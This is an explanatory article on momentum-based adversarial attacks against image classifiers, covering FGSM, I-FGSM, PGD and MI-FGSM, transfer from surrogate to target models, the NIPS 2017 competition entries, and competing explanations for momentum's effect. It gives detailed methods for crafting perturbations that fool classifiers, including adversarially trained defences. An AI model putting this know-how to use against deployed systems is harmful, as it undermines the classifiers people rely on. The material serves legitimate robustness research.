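# Momentum in adversarial attacks: how accumulated gradients affect attack strength and transfer

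## Gradient attacks and the two kinds of momentum

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate small change to a picture, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The attacker finds the change by optimisation, repeatedly computing how the classifier's error responds to each pixel and nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the error. The simplest attacks use only the latest computation at each step. Since 2017 researchers have added a running record of the results from earlier steps, a technique called momentum that they borrowed from neural network training. They report gains mostly on models the attacker had no access to, which is somewhat surprising because the computation doesn't use those models.

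### The attacker's problem

A classifier turns an image x into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the output fits the true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient, ∇J(x, y), which has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

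Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

maximise J(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint keeps every change within ε, the perturbation budget. A common budget is 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 16/255 when pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments at or below this budget because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

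The attacker's goal is a wrong label, and the loss is a proxy for it. A higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but does not ensure one, and Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. The targeted algorithm differs only in using the chosen class in place of the true one and lowering the loss instead of raising it. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class that the model rated least likely for the picture, and got dogs labelled as aeroplanes.

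### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size at that pixel value.

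Ignoring the sizes of the gradient's components and keeping only their signs suits a per-pixel limit, because each pixel can change by the full limit regardless of how much the others change. Suppose two pixels have gradient (0.8, 0.2) and each can change by at most 1. To a first approximation, a full step on both, (1, 1), raises the loss by 1.0, while a step in proportion to the gradient, (1, 0.25), raises it by only 0.85. If the limit applied to the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, changing one pixel more would mean changing the other less, and the best step would follow the gradient itself. Dong and colleagues list that variant as the fast gradient method (FGM).

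Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for the method on linearity. If a model computes a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w, the worst perturbation within the budget is ε · sign(w). It shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values, so for a fixed budget the shift grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight of 0.001, changing each value by one unit shifts the sum by about 150. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation. With a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, it raised the error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. At the same budget, a maxout network, a type of deep network then in use, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

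A single long step trusts one gradient over the whole distance. Dong and colleagues note that the linear assumption may fail when the distortion is large, and the obvious remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this under the name of the basic iterative method. Most later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))}

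Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any value outside the budget or the range from 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. At a budget of 16 this gives 20 steps, which leaves a few extra for pixels that change direction along the way. Dong and colleagues mention an alternative, α = ε/T for T steps, which keeps the image within the budget without clipping to ε. But a pixel then reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, and each step in the wrong direction leaves it another two steps short.

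In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recognised I-FGSM as projected gradient descent (PGD), an old method for constrained optimisation. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. They used the same update as I-FGSM and described the clipping as a projection onto the set of allowed images. In practice, they added a random starting point within the budget and, for harder tests, many restarts from different points. They explain that the sign step makes the step size easier to choose.

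Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the end points were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. Based on these results, they conjectured that no "first-order adversary", meaning an attacker that uses only gradients, will find much better maxima than PGD finds. An attack with momentum uses only gradients, so if the conjecture holds, momentum can raise the final loss only a little on the model whose gradients the attacker follows, at least once plain PGD has had enough steps and restarts. The conjecture does not cover which of the scattered end points would also fool a different model.

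### The model in hand and the model under attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and gradients of the model to be fooled. This access is often unrealistic, so the attacker instead crafts the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and tries the result on the target model. Transfer is the success of the perturbation on a target other than the surrogate. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies, as defined in the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which calls the target the "victim model".

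Tests by Mądry and colleagues on a network trained to withstand PGD show how much a transferred attack depends on the surrogate. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a perturbation budget of 8. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Seven-step PGD using the network's own gradients reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from a second network trained independently in the same way, and 86.0% when they came from a surrogate trained only on clean images.

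More steps do not help in both settings alike. Wang and colleagues crafted perturbations on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, for 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures with a budget of 16, and gave I-FGSM ten steps:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Success on VGG-16 (a different network) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% |

The iterative attack is nearly perfect on the surrogate but clearly worse than the single-step attack on the other network. Anyone who compared the two by white-box success alone would choose the wrong one for transfer. Researchers added momentum to attacks largely to avoid this trade-off between white-box success and transfer.

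### Momentum in the training of networks

Boris Polyak described the classical form of momentum in 1964 as a way to speed up gradient descent. In the notation of the online essay *Why Momentum Really Works*, with μ for the decay factor, training with momentum adjusts the parameters w to lower a function f in two lines:

zₜ₊₁ = μ · zₜ + ∇f(wₜ)
wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α · zₜ₊₁

The vector z is a running sum of gradients that gives older gradients less weight. The essay describes it as a "short-term memory". When μ = 0, there is no memory and the method is plain gradient descent.

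With μ = 0.9, if an entry of the gradient is 1 at every step, its running sum climbs towards 10. If the entry alternates between 1 and −1, the sum settles into alternating between about 0.53 and −0.53. Momentum therefore amplifies persistent directions relative to oscillating ones, in this case by a factor of nineteen. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) explain why this helps. Where the loss curves gently, the gradient changes slowly, so its contributions accumulate and the method moves faster than plain gradient descent, which would take tiny steps. Polyak showed that, near a minimum, momentum reduces the number of iterations needed to converge by a factor of √R, where R is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. For R = 100, that means a tenth of the steps.

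The saving can also be large in real training. In one test by Sutskever and colleagues, a deep network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces had a training error of 36.4 after 750,000 updates without momentum, and 8.3 with well-tuned classical momentum. But *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* concludes that training behaves much the same with or without momentum in one common regime, where steps are small and random noise in the gradients is the main source of instability.

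Neither finding applies directly to attacks. An attack on one image with a fixed network has no noise from sampling the training data, which is the
setting of the sceptical result. The √R saving concerns many steps towards a minimum, whereas an attack may take only ten, uses only the signs of the gradient, and must keep the image within a box. MI-FGSM, the standard momentum attack, replaces the current gradient in I-FGSM with an accumulated one, and evidence for it has to come from tests on attacks.

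### First moment, second moment, second derivative

A running average of gradients is an estimate of their mean, and statisticians call the mean the first moment. The k-th raw moment of a random quantity Y is the expected value of Yᵏ, as *On Higher-order Moments in Adam* (2019) sets out, so the second raw moment is the expected square. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built their optimiser, now a default choice for training networks, on running estimates of both:

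mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ
vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

Here gₜ is the current gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are decay factors, 0.9 and 0.999 by default. The step is proportional to m divided by the square root of v. The square, square root and division apply to each entry separately. The update also corrects for m and v starting at zero and includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

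*Rapidly Adapting Moment Estimation* (2019) emphasizes that the first moment keeps the signs of the gradients, while the second loses them through squaring. If a gradient entry alternates between 1 and −1, its mean is near 0 and its mean square is 1, so Adam barely moves the corresponding input entry. If the gradient entry is always 0.01, its mean and root mean square are both 0.01, so Adam takes a full step despite the tiny gradient. Dividing by the square root of the second moment thus evens out differences of scale between entries. With both decay factors at zero, the ratio becomes g/|g|, the sign of the gradient, and the update reduces to an I-FGSM step.

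In the literature on attacks, "first-order momentum" means the running record of gradients, and "second-order momentum" means the record of squared gradients. The second name can mislead, because in optimisation "second-order" has long described methods that use second derivatives, which measure the curvature of the loss. These derivatives form the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of input values. For the 224-by-224 image above, it has more than 22 billion entries. Second-order momentum needs only the gradients already computed and stores one number per pixel value.

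The squared gradient and the second derivative can differ greatly. On a straight slope of steepness 5, the squared gradient is 25 and the second derivative is 0, while at the top of a sharp peak the squared gradient is 0 and the second derivative is large in magnitude. Kingma and Ba accordingly present Adam as a first-order method, and *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) still classes it as one. Other texts are less strict about the distinction. *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022), for example, describes the running average of squared gradients as "second-order information".

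Confusing second-order momentum with second-order methods is somewhat understandable, since Kingma and Ba note that v approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is statistically related to curvature. But that interpretation depends on gradients from many training examples, and an attacker has only the gradients for one image along one path. An attack with second-order momentum is still a first-order adversary in the sense of Mądry and colleagues.

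### Two pixels, three steps

A toy case makes it possible to compare attacks by hand. Let the image have two pixels, let the attacker take three steps of size 1 within a budget of 3, and suppose that the gradients at the three steps are (0.8, 0.2), (−0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.5). The absolute values in each pair add up to 1, so no step outweighs another. The plain iterative attack adds up the signs:

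| Step | Gradient | Sign step | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (−1, +1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (+1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The attack ends at (1, 1), with a third of the budget used on each pixel. It reaches that point on the first step, and the next two steps cancel out, even though each of the three steps is the best one available for its gradient.

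Averaging over the three steps gives the attacker information that no single gradient contains. The mean gradient is about (0.33, 0.13), which favours increasing both pixels, the first more strongly. The mean squared gradient is about (0.33, 0.26), which shows only that the slopes were of similar size in both pixels.

Fixing the gradients in advance is a simplification. A real attack computes each gradient at the current image, so two attacks that start the same way get different gradients once their steps differ. The effect may not be small, because networks are quite non-linear along the directions that attackers take. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The three fixed pairs can therefore show only how each rule turns a given list of gradients into steps, not which rule reaches a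 higher loss or which one transfers.

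## The first momentum attack and the 2017 competition

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) accumulates the gradients that the plain attack discards after each step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, later revised as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. The same team won both attack tracks of a large public competition that year with momentum attacks, which helped make MI-FGSM the standard baseline for later papers.

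### The algorithm line by line

MI-FGSM starts from the clean image with an empty record, g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same total size before it is added to the running sum. Dong and colleagues added this step because they noticed that the gradient's scale varies between iterations. Without this step, a gradient ten times as large would count ten times as much in the sum. I-FGSM doesn't need it because it takes the sign of each gradient, which discards the scale.

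Cross-entropy makes large variations in gradient size likely. Its gradient contains the model's prediction error as a factor, which with two classes is one minus the probability of the true class. If that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01 during the attack, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.99, about a hundredfold. Without normalisation, the gradients computed after the model fails could outweigh all the earlier ones. The choice of norm matters less. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) remark in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that other norms work too.

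The decay factor μ sets how much the previously accumulated gradient counts at each step. With μ = 0, the method is I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues use μ = 1, which makes the accumulated gradient an unweighted sum of all normalised gradients so far. By the final step of a ten-step attack, the first gradient would count 1/512 as much as the last with μ = 0.5, and 512 times as much with μ = 2.

In the second line, the size of an entry in the accumulated gradient does not affect the step length, but it determines how much opposing gradient is needed to reverse that pixel's direction. The step size is α = ε/T, or 1.6 for a budget of 16 and ten steps. This keeps the total change within the budget but can still push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 255, and Dong and colleagues include an explicit clip in the update on their conference poster.

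Here is the two-pixel sequence again, with μ = 1. The gradients already have an L1 norm of 1, so normalising leaves them unchanged:

| Step | Gradient | Record g | Sign step | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.9) | (+1, +1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.0, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (3, 3) |

The attack ends at (3, 3), using the whole budget on both pixels, whereas the plain attack ended at (1, 1). The two negative entries reduce the values in the record but never make them negative. With μ = 0.5, the record would be (0.55, −0.1) at the third step, and the attack would end at (3, 1).

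The same example shows how normalisation keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. If the second gradient were ten times as large, (−3, 7), MI-FGSM would scale it back to (−0.3, 0.7) and still end at (3, 3). A plain sum of the raw gradients would be (−2.2, 7.2) after two steps and (−1.7, 6.7) after three, so the large gradient would determine the direction of both later steps and the attack would end at (−1, 3).

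### Two variants

When the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm) and not to each pixel, the second line becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Each step then has length α and follows the record itself, so pixels with larger entries move further. Dong and colleagues call this variant MI-FGM, dropping the S for "sign". MI-FGSM also has a targeted form, which uses the chosen class and subtracts the step, as targeted I-FGSM does. The two changes can be combined, and neither affects how the record accumulates.

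### One surrogate at a time

The main experiment in the revised paper used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, all of which every model in the test classified correctly. There were seven models. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet, all convolutional networks. The other three had undergone ensemble adversarial training, in which the training set includes adversarial images made with several other models. The budget was 16, both iterative attacks took ten steps, and μ was 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues reported these success rates:

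| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (three-model ensemble) | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (four-model ensemble) | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
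| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Both iterative attacks succeed 100% of the time on the surrogate, so momentum cannot raise the rate there. On every other model, MI-FGSM does best and I-FGSM does worst. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other three ordinary models as the surrogate, giving 24 pairs of surrogate and target. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all 24 pairs, and more than double I-FGSM's rate in 20.

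The doubling is less impressive where the starting success rate is low. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, MI-FGSM succeeded only 15.7% of the time even with the best of the four surrogates. Dong and colleagues call the attack ineffective against adversarially trained models when it uses a single surrogate.

Absolute success rates also depend on the setup. For MI-FGSM transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports 48.8%, while *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports 36.6%. The latter paper reports 14.8% for I-FGSM and 23.5% for FGSM on the same pair. The three attacks rank in the same order in both papers, and MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM is roughly the same size.

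The L2 variant shows that the gain doesn't require the sign step. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 41.0% for the single-step attack, 39.9% for the plain iterative one and 67.6% with momentum. These rates are higher than the ones above, but the budget is also larger. They set the L2 limit at 16√N, the length of a change that moves each of the N pixel values by exactly 16. Any change within the per-pixel budget therefore also satisfies the L2 limit, and so do many changes that move a few pixels by far more than 16.

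### How much memory and how many steps

Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Success on each of the three other ordinary models rose until around μ = 1 and then fell. A peak there is plausible for such a short attack, because the early gradients have almost no effect by the end when μ is much below 1, and the later gradients can hardly change the direction set by the first few when μ is much above 1. Every attack in the sweep used ten steps, so the results don't show whether 1 would also be the best value for an attack of 100 steps.

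They also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both identical to FGSM, so their curves start from the same point. As the number of steps grew, success on the other models gradually declined for I-FGSM and stayed high for MI-FGSM. The first version of the paper has a longer series, with eight surrogates attacked together and two target models, VGG-16 and DenseNet, that were not among them:

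| Steps | VGG-16, I-FGSM | VGG-16, MI-FGSM | DenseNet, I-FGSM | DenseNet, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.5% | 74.0% | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| 12 | 47.1% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 77.9% | 46.2% | 82.9% |

FGSM scored 61.6% and 56.2% on the same two targets. By 20 steps, I-FGSM was well below both figures, even though it fooled each of the eight surrogates on more than 97% of pictures. Extra steps therefore hurt transfer unless the attack uses momentum, in which case they help slightly. Dong and colleagues concluded from this in the first version of their paper that MI-FGSM "eliminates the trade-off" between white-box success and transfer. In the revised version, they wrote that momentum helps to "alleviate" it, which better fits the results on adversarially trained models.

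Another sweep varied the budget from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. Transfer success grew roughly linearly with the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using momentum can reach a given success rate with a less visible perturbation. But the step size was fixed at 1, so larger budgets also meant more steps. Since extra steps hurt I-FGSM but not MI-FGSM, some of the widening gap between them may come from the number of steps rather than the budget.

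### Several surrogates at once

Transfer also improves when the attacker crafts one perturbation against several surrogates together. The reasoning, which Dong and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a perturbation that fools several models at once is more likely to exploit something they share with the target. What they added was a rule for combining the models. They average the logits and then compute a single softmax and a single loss:

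l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x), with weights that add up to 1

The alternatives to averaging the models' logits are to average their probabilities or their losses. The choice matters because the prediction error determines how much weight each model's gradient gets. Suppose there are two surrogates and two classes, and model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 while model B gives it 0.5. If the attacker averages the losses, the gradient of A's logits has a weight of 0.01 and that of B's has a weight of 0.5, so the step mostly follows B, which is already close to failing. Once B has failed, its error approaches 1 and the step follows it even more, while A remains correct. Averaging the logits produces one joint prediction with one error, so the gradients of both models' logits get equal weight.

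To test the rules, Dong and colleagues crafted perturbations on three of the four ordinary models and used the fourth as the target. Averaging logits gave the highest transfer in all twelve combinations of target and attack. With Inception v3 as the target, MI-FGSM reached 87.9% with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. In the first version of the paper, however, three-step I-FGSM did slightly better on VGG-16 with averaged losses (62.4%) than with averaged logits (61.2%).

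The results also make it possible to compare the effect of extra surrogates with the effect of momentum, since both experiments used a budget of 16 and ten steps. The columns for one surrogate give the best rate among the three available:

| Target | One surrogate, I-FGSM | One surrogate, MI-FGSM | Three surrogates, I-FGSM | Three surrogates, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
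| Inception v4 | 22.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7% | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Going from one surrogate to three helps about as much as adding momentum to an attack on one surrogate. On three of the four targets, the two middle columns differ by less than three points. Momentum adds 28 to 39 points with one surrogate and 16 to 26 points with three, so the two gains only partly overlap.

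To attack each adversarially trained model, Dong and colleagues used the other six models as surrogates and ran 20 steps. On Inception v3 with four-model ensemble adversarial training, success rose from 18.7% for I-FGSM to 40.3% for MI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, it rose from 9.9% to 23.3%. They concluded that such models are vulnerable to attackers without access to them. However, the six surrogates included the other two adversarially trained models, and for the first target, one of these had the same architecture and type of training. An attacker with only ordinary models would probably do worse.

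Targeted attacks transferred far less, even with six surrogates, 20 steps and a budget of 48, three times the usual one. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, momentum roughly doubled the share of pictures that got the chosen label, from 9.0% with I-FGSM to 17.6% with MI-FGSM. Momentum made no practical difference against the adversarially trained models. Neither attack reached 1% on them, although both succeeded almost every time on the surrogates. The L2 version reached at most 2.0% on the same models.

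### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a public contest for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Under the rules described by Kurakin and colleagues, entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished pictures and then every defence on the results. Attackers could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 pictures, the organisers drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and allowed 500 seconds of computing time. An untargeted attack earned a point each time one of its pictures fooled a defence. Its final score, scaled to between 0 and 1, is its average success rate over all the defences.

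The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL, which included Dong and Liao, won all three tracks. Its attacks used momentum, and its defence was a separate method that removes noise from pictures before classification. Kurakin and colleagues give the methods of three of the top four untargeted attacks:

| Place | Method | Score | Success against the hardest defence |
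|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TSAIL) | MI-FGSM on eight surrogates | 0.782 | 13.6% |
| 2 (Sangxia) | Iterated FGSM on an ensemble, with random changes to the picture | 0.777 | 34.1% |
| 4 (iwiwi) | A neural network trained to produce perturbations | 0.769 | 13.5% |
| Organisers' best baseline | FGSM | 0.346 | 1.7% |

TSAIL's untargeted entry used a weighted average of the logits of eight models, four with ordinary training and four with adversarial training. Seven models had a weight of 1/7.25 each, and an Inception v3 with an older form of adversarial training had 0.25/7.25. The attack took ten steps with μ = 1. Kurakin and colleagues list a 101-layer ResNet among the models, but *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* lists the 152-layer one.

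The targeted entry used a modified version of MI-FGSM. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and it replaced the sign with rounding to the nearest whole number, limited to the range from −2 to 2. Each pixel could therefore stay the same or change by one or two times the step size, depending on the size of its accumulated gradient. The entry used two surrogates and 40 iterations for budgets below 8, and five surrogates and 20 iterations for larger ones.

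TSAIL scored 0.402 in the targeted track, against 0.369 for the runner-up and 0.200 for the best baseline. Its attack probably did not succeed through transfer in the usual sense. The team reported that it had seen no transfer in targeted attacks and had therefore aimed at several widely used public models, presumably hoping that the defences relied on them. At least one prominent defence did, as the runner-up in the defence track put random resizing and padding in front of the public, adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. That model had two thirds of the weight in TSAIL's attack at small budgets.

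### Momentum's share of the win

TSAIL's winning untargeted entry combined momentum with the logit rule and particular choices of surrogates, weights and number of steps. Its score doesn't separate their effects, and neither does a comparison with the other entries, which differed from it in several ways at once. Sangxia Huang's entry finished within half a percentage point of it, and its published update uses only the current gradients, averaged over the surrogates and over random transformations of the image. Its worst result against any single defence was also much better than the winner's worst. An ensemble attack could evidently do almost as well without momentum if something else helped it transfer. The ranking can't show how Huang's entry would have done with momentum, or TSAIL's without it.

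A later experiment comes closer to an answer. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* reproduces the competition's procedure with TSAIL's eight surrogates and weights, and runs the attack with and without momentum. The targets were the top three defences and three official baseline models. The paper gives these success rates:

| Target | Without momentum (I-FGSM) | With momentum (MI-FGSM) |
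|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (1st-place defence) | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| iyswim (2nd-place defence) | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Anil Thomas (3rd-place defence) | 30.9% | 46.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Inception v3 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Average | 62.4% | 66.4% |

Momentum's average gain is only four points because all three baselines were among the surrogates. On those three, momentum lowers the attack's success by up to one point. On the three submitted defences it adds about nine points on average, though almost nothing against TSAIL's own denoiser. Many competition entries may have relied on public models that were also in the ensemble. To the extent that they did, a high overall score reflects near-white-box success, where momentum adds little.

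Even the four-point average gain from momentum is a rough estimate. The same table includes the winning attack's official competition results on these six targets, which average 64.2%, or 2.2 points less than the reproduction. That difference is more than half the size of the gain, and the paper attributes it to the random choice of budgets.

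## Why accumulated gradients may transfer better

MI-FGSM gets all its gradients from the surrogate, so any gain on another model has to come from how it uses them. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Momentum may carry the image past weak spots that only the surrogate has. It may change the image more within the same per-pixel limit. Or it may help for the same reasons that some training methods help a network handle new data. More than one of these could be true, but they imply different results when the plain and momentum attacks change the image by the same amount.

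### Escaping the surrogate's own weak spots

Models trained on the same task learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes. Around a given picture, one network may have small pockets of wrong labels that other networks lack. Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM gets trapped in such pockets, which are local maxima of the surrogate's loss, because it follows only the latest gradient. A running sum of gradients changes direction less easily, so it may carry the attack past them. If so, MI-FGSM's adversarial examples should transfer better than I-FGSM's, even when the perturbations are no larger.

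As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average similarity over 1,000 images was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, so MI-FGSM's updates were more stable.

Some of that stability comes from the accumulation itself, because with μ = 1 each accumulated gradient includes all of the previous one. Even if the gradients were all equally long and at right angles to one another, so that no direction persisted, the similarity between the sum of t gradients and the sum of t + 1 would be √(t/(t + 1)), which is 0.71 between the first two steps and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth. Taking signs would lower these values to roughly 0.5 and 0.8 for normally distributed entries. A higher similarity therefore doesn't show that I-FGSM was stuck in a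 local maximum or that MI-FGSM escaped from one. The measurement also doesn't involve a target model, so it doesn't measure transfer.

Later measurements suggest that the arithmetic of accumulation matters a good deal. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that gradients from different steps had a cosine similarity close to zero before accumulation. After accumulation, the similarity rose within a few steps and levelled off. They also report that the similarity was nearly 0.3 lower between the first and third steps than between the eighth and tenth. Unrelated gradients of equal length would give a gap of 0.32 with μ = 1, so the reported gap can be explained without a persistent direction.

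Wang, Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for consistent gradients. For a small step, the change in loss is roughly the dot product of the step and the gradient. A step that agrees in sign with the gradients at other iterations should therefore raise the loss at those iterations too. But this is the surrogate's loss, and plain I-FGSM already fools the surrogate almost every time. To explain transfer, the argument would also have to link the surrogate's gradients to the target's.

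Their proposed attack first takes several preliminary steps with an enlarged step size, then returns to the clean image and starts the real attack with the accumulated gradient. They report an average gain of 6.4% over the best earlier method against defended models. This result fits the idea that a better initial direction avoids bad maxima. However, starting with an accumulated gradient also makes the changes to pixels reverse direction less often, which should produce a larger perturbation.

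It is also unclear what makes a local maximum "poor". The PGD runs by Mądry and colleagues ended at scattered points with nearly the same loss. If that holds here, the poor maxima are poor only for transfer, and an attacker can't recognise them from the surrogate's loss.

### Larger changes within the same limit

Dong and colleagues briefly mention another possibility: steadier updates may increase the perturbation's L2 length. In the two-pixel example, the plain attack changes the pixels by (1, 1) in total, a length of 1.41, while the momentum attack changes them by (3, 3), a length of 4.24. A single FGSM step with the full budget also reaches (3, 3), because both entries of the first gradient are positive, so momentum's only benefit in this example is that it uses the whole budget.

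If length is the cause, a plain attack should transfer as well as one with momentum once its perturbation is equally long. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. They measured length as the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. With a budget of 16, RMSE can't exceed 16. They report typical values of about 7 for PGD and 12 for PGD with momentum. FGSM comes closest to the maximum. For comparison, ten steps of 1.6 with random signs would give an RMSE of about 5, so many pixel values in a plain attack probably go back and forth during much of the attack.

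The study compared seven optimisers: plain gradient steps, classical momentum, Nesterov momentum (which looks ahead before computing the gradient), Adam, two relatives of Adam, and M-SVAG, which adjusts momentum steps for the variance of the gradients. Chen and colleagues selected 1,000 ImageNet images and excluded those the surrogate already misclassified. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and averaged the error rates of nine target models, three of them adversarially trained.

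In the first experiment, every attack was stopped at the same surrogate loss. Adam and related methods transferred best, followed by M-SVAG and then plain gradient steps. The two momentum methods tied for last. The order for RMSE was the same, except that plain steps came ahead of M-SVAG. The overall pattern held on all four surrogates.

Momentum thus did worse than no momentum, the reverse of the usual result. The stopping rule may be the reason, since an attack that reaches the set loss sooner has less time to spread its changes across the image. Whatever the cause, momentum lost its advantages in transfer and length in the same experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steady directions are enough to improve transfer.

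Two details make the comparison with MI-FGSM less direct. The general update in the paper adds the gradient itself rather than its sign. The paper also gives the usual stopping loss as 0.03. If this were cross-entropy on the true label, the surrogate would still assign the correct class a probability of 97%, so the paper presumably defines the loss differently.

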